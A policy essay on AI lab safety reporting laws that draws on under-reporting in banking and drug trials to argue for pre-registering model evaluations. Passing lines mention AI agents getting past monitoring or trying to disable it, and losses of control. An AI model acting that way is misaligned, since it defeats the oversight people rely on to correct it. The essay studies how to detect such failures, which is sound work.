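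On 18 November, the Governor of California announced further recommendations that are not yet law (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They include wider incident reporting, transparency about automated AI research, and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testing during training would help most with early warning, because outsiders could see a lab cutting corners before it released the model.

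### Which developers fall outside

The 10²⁶ threshold misses some models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December. A company that has trained a frontier model but falls below the $500 million revenue threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts such as the release date. It doesn't need a safety framework or have to publish its risk assessments. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

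None of the three state laws exempts Chinese labs. New York's covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so the law would cover it if it trained a large enough model and offered it to New Yorkers. Smaller Chinese labs may fall below one of the thresholds. Even when the law applies, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

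The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, and companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. But no major Chinese lab was among the first signatories of the code. So if an American lab says it is hurrying because of a Chinese rival, outsiders will find it hard to check what the rival is doing.

### What the federal proposals would add

Other states' laws are likely to have the same gaps shown in the table. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, on requiring labs to publish and implement safety frameworks.

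*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go beyond current law. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a lab releases an advanced model. The applications would give officials a dated record of planned releases to compare with rivals' launches.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Depending on their access, the evaluators might see managers dropping tests or moving chips away from safety research, and could ask why. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so officials would need regular measurements of each lab's pace. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

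## Under-reporting in finance and what reduced it

All of these laws rely on labs to describe themselves accurately. Banks and listed companies have had similar duties for decades, and some have deliberately under-reported when accurate reporting would have cost them money. Economists have good measurements of several under-reporting methods, because trading losses, lawsuits and bankruptcies eventually produce figures to compare with the reported ones.

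### Why silence can hide bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under ideal conditions, companies would disclose everything without any law requiring it. In a simple example, companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the score they expect. A company can keep its score secret but can't lie about it. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume the average of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect a silent company to score about 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only the company with the lowest score has no reason to publish, and customers correctly assume that any silent company has the lowest score.

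This fails in practice partly because disclosure can help competitors, as Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983. Suppose publishing takes the equivalent of 20 points from a company because rivals learn from it. A company with score *x* gets *x* − 20 if it publishes. If every company below *x* stays silent, customers assume a silent company has the group's average score, *x*/2. The two values are equal when *x* is 40, so companies below 40 stay silent and customers can't tell a 39 from a 0. Labs also argue that disclosing their compute and training methods would help competitors, and this is often a fair argument.

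Ronald Dye added in 1985 that outsiders may not know whether a company has the information. If a quarter of the companies have never measured their safety, those with scores below 33 can hide among them. Half of the silent companies then don't know their scores, which would average 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers assume a silent company scores 33, so a company that scores 30 looks better by saying nothing. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish a lab that never ran a dangerous-capability test from one that ran it and disliked the result, unless the lab has to say which tests it ran.

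Readers can also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or withhold it, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more if the guess was high. In theory, a second player who is shown nothing should guess 1.

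Players showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't shown. For example, if players hide only 1s and 2s, and both are equally common, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so a guess of 2.5 is too high and rewards the player for hiding the number. On average, the players who withheld numbers had accurately predicted this lack of scepticism, and those who expected more trusting guesses withheld more.

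The guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. People who read lab reports seldom learn what a lab left out, so they are in a similar position. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by publishing a list of the questions each lab declined to answer.

### Banks that understated their trading risk

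Banks have to fund part of their trading with equity capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Riskier trading requires more capital, but large banks estimate the risk with their own models. The standard measure is value-at-risk, or VaR. A bank's daily VaR at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed VaR about 0.63 times a quarter on average.

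Each of these larger losses is called an exception. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it should not have more exceptions. If exceptions are too frequent, the bank has underestimated its risk, whatever the size of its bets. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports a VaR 20% too low will average about two exceptions a quarter. A bank that reports its VaR correctly would still have two or more in about 13% of quarters by chance, so one quarter's count is weak evidence that a bank is underestimating its risk.

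*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from accurate reports | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Banks short of capital had more exceptions than others, which suggests that the jump during the financial crisis wasn't only the result of markets surprising everyone. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with a sample average of 0.54. The analysis compared each bank with its own average and allowed for whatever affected all banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a market crash can explain the result.

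A bank's model might still have deteriorated just as its capital ran low. Begley and colleagues tested this using a threshold in the rules. Banks with up to four exceptions in a year are in a "green" zone, and a fifth moves them into a "yellow" zone, with closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. A bank that has already passed the threshold has less to lose from another exception, and banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but that is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

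Backtesting, the regulators' term for comparing forecasts with outcomes, thus exposed the under-reporting. It did not prevent under-reporting, partly because the penalty comes later, while a bank short of capital needs relief now. The penalty can also be too small. A bank's capital requirement for trading is its ten-day VaR times a multiplier, which starts at 3 and rises to 4 after ten exceptions. A bank that honestly reports a ten-day VaR of $500 million needs $1.5 billion in capital. If it reports $350 million instead, it needs $1.05 billion, or $1.4 billion at the maximum multiplier, so it still gains from under-reporting unless supervisors also make it fix its model.

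Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and exceptions was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the banks' reports were "least informative precisely when they matter the most". Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger data set, and modeled a regulator that sets capital requirements and penalties together so that banks have a reason to report truthfully.

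When a rival is close, a lab could similarly choose milder assumptions to estimate the risk from its internal models. Regulators could backtest these estimates if labs stated them as forecasts, such as how many times a month agents will get past the monitoring.

### Balance sheets on reporting day

A company's published balance sheet usually describes a single day, the last of the quarter or year. The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in September 2008, used this to hide some of its debt.

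Lehman borrowed heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. A repo is really a loan, and accountants normally record it as one. But when Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash, accounting rules let it record a sale. Lehman called these deals Repo 105. It used the cash to pay down other debts just before the quarter ended, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller. After the quarter ended, Lehman borrowed again to buy back the securities, and its leverage (how heavily it relied on debt) "spiked back up again" (The Economist, 2010).

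A bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate Lehman's collapse. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he found that Lehman had removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet at the end of 2007, $49 billion at the end of the next quarter and $50 billion a quarter later. Institutional Investor quotes his conclusion that Lehman did this to report "significantly lower net leverage numbers than reality". If a bank had $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of equity, hiding $50 billion of assets would cut its reported ratio of assets to equity from 16 to 14.

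Other banks reduced their borrowing at quarter-ends without disguising loans as sales. This has been more common among banks that report only quarter-end figures than among those that must also report averages over the quarter. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that reporting averages helps. A brief reduction has much less effect on an average. If the bank with $400 billion of assets hides $50 billion for a tenth of the quarter, its quarter-end figure falls to $350 billion but its average falls only to $395 billion. To lower the average by the full $50 billion, it would have to do without those assets all quarter.

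But averages don't stop a bank from reclassifying what it owns. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, but a bank that says it will hold a bond to maturity can keep the loss out of its reported capital. According to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024), US banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities as rates rose in 2022, which softened the effect on their books. Only 6% of US banking assets were hedged against interest-rate risk with derivatives, so most of the risk remained. The accounting rules permitted the reclassification, and outsiders could find it in the banks' filings.

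If a lab reports its compute allocation for a single date, managers could lend the safety team extra chips that day and take them back the next.

### Profits just above zero

Investors dislike losses, even small ones. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that surprisingly few US companies reported small losses and surprisingly many reported small profits.

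To see the pattern, researchers divide each company's net income by the market value of its shares at the start of the year. They sort the results into narrow brackets and compare the number of companies in each with a smooth curve. With brackets 0.5% wide, a company worth $1 billion is in the smallest loss bracket if it loses up to $5 million. For 1997, *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) reports 36% fewer companies in that bracket than the curve predicted, and 40% more in the smallest profit bracket. Before 1995, about half of the expected small losses were missing.

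The usual explanation, which is plausible but disputed, is that managers push small losses above zero by adjusting the accounts or by changing the business itself, for example by postponing maintenance. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, could not confirm that discretionary accounting adjustments caused the pattern. Taxes may also contribute by pulling profits down towards zero, and one-off charges by pushing losses further below it. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) reply that the pattern doesn't result from how researchers scale earnings or select companies, and that it is stronger where companies gain more from reaching the benchmark. Even if managers caused the whole pattern, it would not prove that any particular company with a small profit had cheated.

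A lab could stop a training run just below 10²⁶ operations, or choose test settings that keep a model just under a safety threshold. Outsiders would struggle to detect this statistically, because the bunching test needs data from thousands of companies and there are only a handful of frontier labs.

### Interest rates that banks reported themselves

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, set interest payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. It was based on a survey in which each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. For the main dollar rate, the administrator eventually surveyed 16 banks, discarded the four highest and four lowest answers, and averaged the other eight.

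Discarding extreme answers didn't stop manipulation. If 16 banks gave honest answers spaced evenly from 3.00% to 3.15%, the middle eight would run from 3.04% to 3.11% and average 3.075%. If the bank at 3.11% reported 2.90% instead, the administrator would discard its answer, but another bank's 3.03% would move into the middle group and the average would fall to 3.065%. Even that small a change is worth about $250,000 on $10 billion of three-month contracts.

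Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted rates to raise or lower them for profit. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay British and American authorities about £290 million, and other banks later paid more. Investigators relied heavily on emails and chat messages, because the rates were judgments and a deliberately false rate could look like an honest mistake.

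Regulators first tried to repair Libor. Among other changes, the administrator delayed publication of each bank's submissions by three months, so that banks had less reason to use them to look healthy. Later, regulators moved most dollar contracts to a rate calculated from actual overnight loans, and the main dollar Libor rates stopped using banks' submissions in June 2023. The new rate is much harder to fake, because someone would have to make real loans at a bad price to move it. However, government bonds secure those loans, so the rate contains little information about how risky the banks are.

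Labs' estimates of how much AI speeds up their research are open to the same manipulation when they depend on the judgment of the labs' own staff.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act achieved

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its annual and quarterly accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Management must assess the company's internal controls (the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud), and larger companies must have auditors examine them too. The act also set up a board to oversee auditors and limited the other services they could sell to companies they audit.

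The Sarbanes-Oxley Act at first seemed to have ended the bunching of reported profits just above zero. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the pattern vanished soon after the act and did not return.

Chardonnens and colleagues offer a different explanation. Around 2000, stock markets included many young internet and biotechnology companies with almost no sales but high share prices. A $5 million loss at a company worth $2 billion is only 0.25% of its market value, which puts it in the smallest loss bracket. These companies would have filled the gap below zero even if managers elsewhere had become no more honest. When companies with sales below $2 million are excluded, the bunching declines gradually from the 1990s, with no sharp drop in 2002. It also reappears at times, as in 2010, when 41% of the expected losses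 in the smallest bracket were missing.

They suggest that changes at the New York Stock Exchange may have mattered more. The exchange had treated profits as an important condition for staying listed, but it relaxed that condition in 1995 and again in 1999. If they are right, reducing the reward for reaching a threshold did more than punishing people who cheated to reach it. The act may still have had some effect, but the gradual decline in bunching is no longer strong evidence of one.

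A smoother pattern may not mean more honest accounts either. *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance* reports that US companies with small profits or small losses inflated their results between 2002 and 2011. If companies on both sides of zero do this, the bunching disappears even though the manipulation continues.

Quarterly accounts provide somewhat better evidence that audits helped. Executives certify both quarterly and annual accounts, but only the annual ones need a full audit. After 2002, the bunching persisted in quarterly earnings and declined less than in annual earnings. We would expect this if audits restrain managers more than certification does, but quarterly accounts also contain more estimates, which makes them easier to adjust.

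Certification did not stop Lehman from hiding those assets in 2007 and 2008, although the act already applied to its executives. The examiner concluded that the chief executive and two finance chiefs had been "grossly negligent", according to The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010). He reached that conclusion in March 2010, 18 months after the bank failed. Certification may have deterred executives elsewhere, but this is hard to measure because the rule applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time. For a lab, a senior executive's signature would mainly help investigators establish afterwards who was responsible.

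### How much fraud stays hidden

Enforcement records include only detected fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate undetected fraud.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003, but only if it had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it.

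If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's clients, then

share of fraud normally detected = (rate exposed at other companies) ÷ (rate exposed at Andersen's clients)

For example, exposure rates of 1% and 3% would mean that people normally detect a third of fraud. The estimates vary with the type of misconduct:

| Type of misconduct | Share normally detected |
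|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped reveal | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud in class-action lawsuits | 47% |
| Cases leading to accounting enforcement by the US securities regulator | 52% |

The best overall estimate, which combines the two types that new auditors were most likely to find, is that 33% of fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later detected. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate that roughly 10% were committing fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the companies settled the lawsuits out of court and nobody proved intent.

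The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this before the collapse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. But the scrutiny probably missed some fraud at Andersen's clients, in which case more than two-thirds normally stays hidden. In a survey described by Havelock, finance chiefs were more pessimistic. They estimated that one company in five misrepresents its earnings, although their definition may include manipulation that the rules allow.

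The one-third figure can't be applied directly to AI labs, which have different secrets and far fewer people checking them. But outsiders could adapt the method. When a subpoena or a new auditor forces a lab to list its past incidents, outsiders could check how many the lab had already disclosed. For example, if the public had known about eight of the 80 or so losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI before it was filed, the detection rate would have been about 10%.

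Dyck and colleagues also estimate how much Sarbanes-Oxley would have to reduce fraud to pay for itself. They put the cost of corporate fraud at 1.6% of the value of US listed companies each year, or $254 billion in 2004. Complying with the act cost about $19.9 billion a year. If 10% of companies commit fraud, lowering that rate by one percentage point would save about $25 billion a year, so the act would need to lower it by about 0.8 points (they round this to 1). That is a modest reduction, but the calculation doesn't show that the act achieved it.

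Investors seem to have expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to do more good than harm. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior* found that share prices rose on events that made the act more likely to pass and fell on events that made it less likely, and concluded that the benefits significantly outweighed the costs. This is fairly weak evidence, because share prices in the summer of 2002 were also reacting to other news, including new scandals. At most, it shows what investors expected before companies had paid for any internal-control audits under the act.

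## Under-reporting in pharmaceuticals and what reduced it

Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own products and see every result, much as AI labs do with their own safety tests. Doctors mostly see the trials published in medical journals, but the companies give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a much fuller record. Medical researchers can therefore count some of the hidden results, whereas economists can only estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden.

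### What doctors could read about antidepressants

A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. It states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data, and later submits the results and the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with what journals published for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants against a placebo, with 12,564 patients.

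| The FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did, though the drugs still beat the placebo in the full data.

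Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. A lab publishes its own system cards, so rejection by a journal can't explain an omission.

The table also shows that a missing article was a more reliable sign of a disappointing result than an article reporting success was of a good one. Of the 23 trials with no article, 22 (96%) had not been positive. Of the 48 articles that reported success, 37 (77%) described trials that the FDA also considered positive. But doctors could notice a missing article only if they knew that the trial existed, and usually they didn't. A public register of trials solves this problem.

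Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). Journals exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as for the older drugs, and not at all when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

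Six of the other eight negative trials never appeared in a journal. The remaining two appeared only in one article, which pooled them and handled dropouts by a different method, making the combined result statistically significant. With the original method, the pooled result was not significant (p = 0.27).

The paper's list of trials suggests that registration helped. All 22 trials with a public registry number were published in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without a number were not. But five of those six tested the same drug, so one company's habits may explain most of the difference. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have made companies more open.

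### Study 329 and its changed outcomes

A company can also publish a trial and misreport it. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. The 2001 article on the trial called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective". *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) checked this claim against company documents that had emerged in litigation. The documents showed that paroxetine had failed on all eight outcomes specified in the protocol before the trial, and that it had done harm.

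A medical communications company had drafted the article, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, and SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents.

Researchers can make a failed trial look successful by reporting outcomes that they did not choose in advance, a practice known as outcome switching. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is

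1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This figure is lower in practice because real outcomes overlap, but a company that can choose its main outcome after the trial still has a good chance of finding a flattering one. In the 2008 antidepressant study, all 11 articles that wrongly conveyed success highlighted a positive result that was not the planned main outcome, and nine omitted the planned outcome's result.

Other researchers later obtained the original case forms for about a third of Study 329's participants. They found that the company had put some side effects in milder categories, such as "mood lability" instead of "suicidality", according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. A lab could similarly record an agent's attempt to disable monitoring as a software error.

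New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, and the company settled for $2.5 million. It later had to post the results of all its trials online. This allowed Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) to analyse the published and unpublished trials together in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

### Vioxx and its missing heart attacks

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart disease. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) notes that critics accused the company of withholding results that showed this risk.

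The best-known example is the VIGOR trial, which compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. The article reporting the trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, counted 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. Lawyers suing Merck later obtained an internal memo from July 2000 that listed three more, all in the Vioxx group. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about these cases more than four months before publication.

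The three cases raised the ratio of heart attacks only from about 4 to 5. But all three patients were at low risk, which undermined the article's suggestion that the danger was limited to high-risk patients. The authors replied that the cases had occurred after a preset cutoff date. The cutoff for heart problems, however, was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better, and the article did not mention the difference. A lab could get the same effect by counting an agent's successes for four weeks and its control failures for three.

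Merck had reported the three heart attacks to the FDA, which made them public in early 2001. Doctors who relied on the article did not get a warning from the journal until almost five years later.

### How registration became compulsory

The US government launched a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies and researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. From 2005, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling its first participant, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. The rate of registration rose by 73% in five months that year. The journals had no legal power to require registration, but researchers and companies wanted to publish in them.

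In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors (the organisations responsible for the trials) to post results on the registry. Results are generally due one year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered until 2017, when a final rule took effect and settled the question.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and on time or late for 63.8%. The share posted on time had stopped improving in mid-2018. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors, after adjustment for other differences. US government agencies did worst,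 posting 31.4% of their results on time.

Late registration also remains common. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

### Fines that nobody collected

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for missing results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019 but found no record of any fine. The maximum has since risen to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*.

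In April 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 study. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined, so the improvement is uncertain. Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026) reports that sponsors in Europe post only 48% of results on time and that regulators there are introducing new enforcement measures.

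The FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026, about more than 3,000 trials. Formal action is much rarer. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the agency had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. A July copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

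A sponsor that receives a formal notice has 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine. A company that wants to hide a bad result can therefore wait for a notice that will probably never come, and if one does, avoid a fine by correcting the problem in time. But the few formal notices sent do seem to work. The FDA's list shows a response letter for each of the six it sent before 2026, and the campaign group UAEM calls such notices highly successful. After UAEM petitioned the FDA, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices too but declined to start fining sponsors, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

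Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a law firm's blog, think most sponsors miss deadlines, lose staff or never decide who should file. The poor record of government agencies supports their view, because agencies have no share price to protect. But such lapses should affect favorable and unfavorable results about equally, and in the antidepressant studies companies almost never failed to report a favorable one. Outsiders could check a lab the same way by asking whether its missing tests are mostly those for dangerous abilities.

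### What happened when researchers had to choose an outcome first

The most striking evidence for advance registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

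Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present those as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 (56%) would have looked successful, almost the same share as before.

That match suggests that registration caused the drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, so a new treatment had less room to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Still, better care alone is unlikely to have cut the success rate by a factor of seven. A comparison of registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be stronger evidence.

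### Harms that appear after approval

Trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so regulators also rely on reports from doctors, patients and companies after a drug goes on sale. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that go unreported. The median estimate was 94%.

At a 6% reporting rate, six reports represent about 100 actual cases. If the number of reports then doubles, the drug may have become twice as harmful, or doctors may have started reporting 12% of cases. Incident counts from AI labs are just as ambiguous, because a lab that improves its monitoring will find more incidents even if its agents behave no worse.

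Most of this under-reporting happens because doctors are busy and often can't tell whether a drug caused a symptom, not for strategic reasons. Manufacturers have clearer duties, including telling the FDA within 15 days about side effects that are both serious and unexpected. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014 and found that manufacturers had sent about 10% of them late. Reports were more likely to be late when the patient had died. Deaths may take longer to investigate, but companies also have more to lose from reporting them. The study covers only reports that eventually arrived, so it can't show how many were never sent.

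Even if AI labs report as promptly as drug manufacturers, some incident reports will probably miss California's own 15-day deadline, possibly including reports of the worst incidents.

The FDA can also require a company to keep studying a drug after approval. Hilzenrath's *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (2026) reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. RAPS's *Study* (July 2026) reports that companies had completed such work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined and had published most of the results. Both can be true because a late study may still be finished, but the delay means patients take the drug for longer before the results are known. If an AI lab releases a model and promises to finish testing it later, people will likewise use the model before the results are known.

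### Registering model evaluations in advance

Labs could register each planned evaluation before anyone knows its result. Each rule in the table would block a method that drug companies used.

| What a lab would register | What it would prevent | Example from medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Every planned test, with its dates and staff hours | Dropping a test without anyone noticing | 22 unpublished antidepressant trials |
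| The main measure, and the score that triggers safeguards | Choosing a flattering measure afterwards | Study 329 |
| Definitions of each type of failure | Relabelling serious failures as minor ones | Study 329's side effects |
| One cutoff date for good and bad outcomes | Counting successes for longer than failures | Vioxx |
| A separate result for each test | Hiding failures in a combined score | Two pooled antidepressant trials |

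The lab should also register how many attempts and which tools the model will get. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a danger threshold, so that it has a 50% chance of scoring below it in any one run. If the lab tries four settings and reports only the lowest score, the chance of an apparently safe result rises to 94% (1 − 0.5⁴, assuming the runs are independent). Registering a single setting keeps that chance at 50%.

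Each entry would stay open until the lab marked the test as completed, shortened, replaced or cancelled, with a date and a reason. For example, a lab registers a hacking test with 200 tasks. A rival launches a model, and the lab releases its own four days later, after finishing 60 tasks. The lab could describe those 60 as the whole test in its system card, but anyone who checked the registry would see that 140 tasks were missing and that the lab had stopped soon after the rival's launch.

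A registry also lets outsiders check compliance. DeVito and colleagues wrote software that compares each trial's due date with its results, and Oxford's Bennett Institute still uses this approach for a public tracker called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The software works because ClinicalTrials.gov stores dates in standard fields. Similar software would be hard to write for system cards, which are long documents that each lab arranges in its own way. If some tests were too sensitive to describe, a regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only the entry number, dates and status.

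Medical journals have taken the idea further with Registered Reports. Editors review a study's question and methods and decide whether to publish before the researchers have any results. By 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered this, though few major medical journals did. Before running each test, a lab could similarly commit to publishing the result and to a specific response if the model exceeds the threshold.

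### Where the analogy breaks

Drug companies can't easily run a large trial in secret, because they need hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. An AI lab, however, can run an evaluation on its own computers in an afternoon, look at the score and only then register the test. Requiring registration before the main training run ends would help, because the finished model wouldn't exist yet. The lab could still test earlier versions and predict the result, so outside evaluators should run the most important tests.

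A drug also stays the same throughout years of trials, while a lab may change its model every week. Writing a new plan for each version would take too much time, so a lab could register one plan for a family of models and record which tests it will repeat for each new version. The deadline for results would also have to be much shorter than the year a drug sponsor gets, because at its recent pace of one release every 29 days, Anthropic could launch 12 more models in that time. A lab's results should be due by the release date, except for tests that take longer and that the lab lists as unfinished.

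The most important difference is that the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. Companies kept the results of some antidepressant trials out of journals but gave them to the FDA because they could not sell the drugs otherwise. On the public registry, where the only threat was a fine that regulators never imposed, sponsors posted 41% of results on time. No US law requires an AI lab to get approval before releasing a model, although Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would change that.

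Until then, a registry for AI evaluations would need pressure from some other source, like the pressure journals applied in 2005. Government agencies and large companies could refuse to buy a model unless the lab had registered its tests. Third-party evaluators could refuse to let labs cite their work on unregistered tests, but they have less leverage than the journals had because they depend on the labs for access.

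## How outsiders can check what labs report

A lab that registers its tests in advance can still register false dates. It profits from misreporting when

gain from misreporting > chance of detection × penalty

The penalties in current US law are tiny compared with the leading labs' revenue. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Split equally, that is about $137 million a day each. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which such a lab takes in about every ten minutes. Even a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1.4 million a day.

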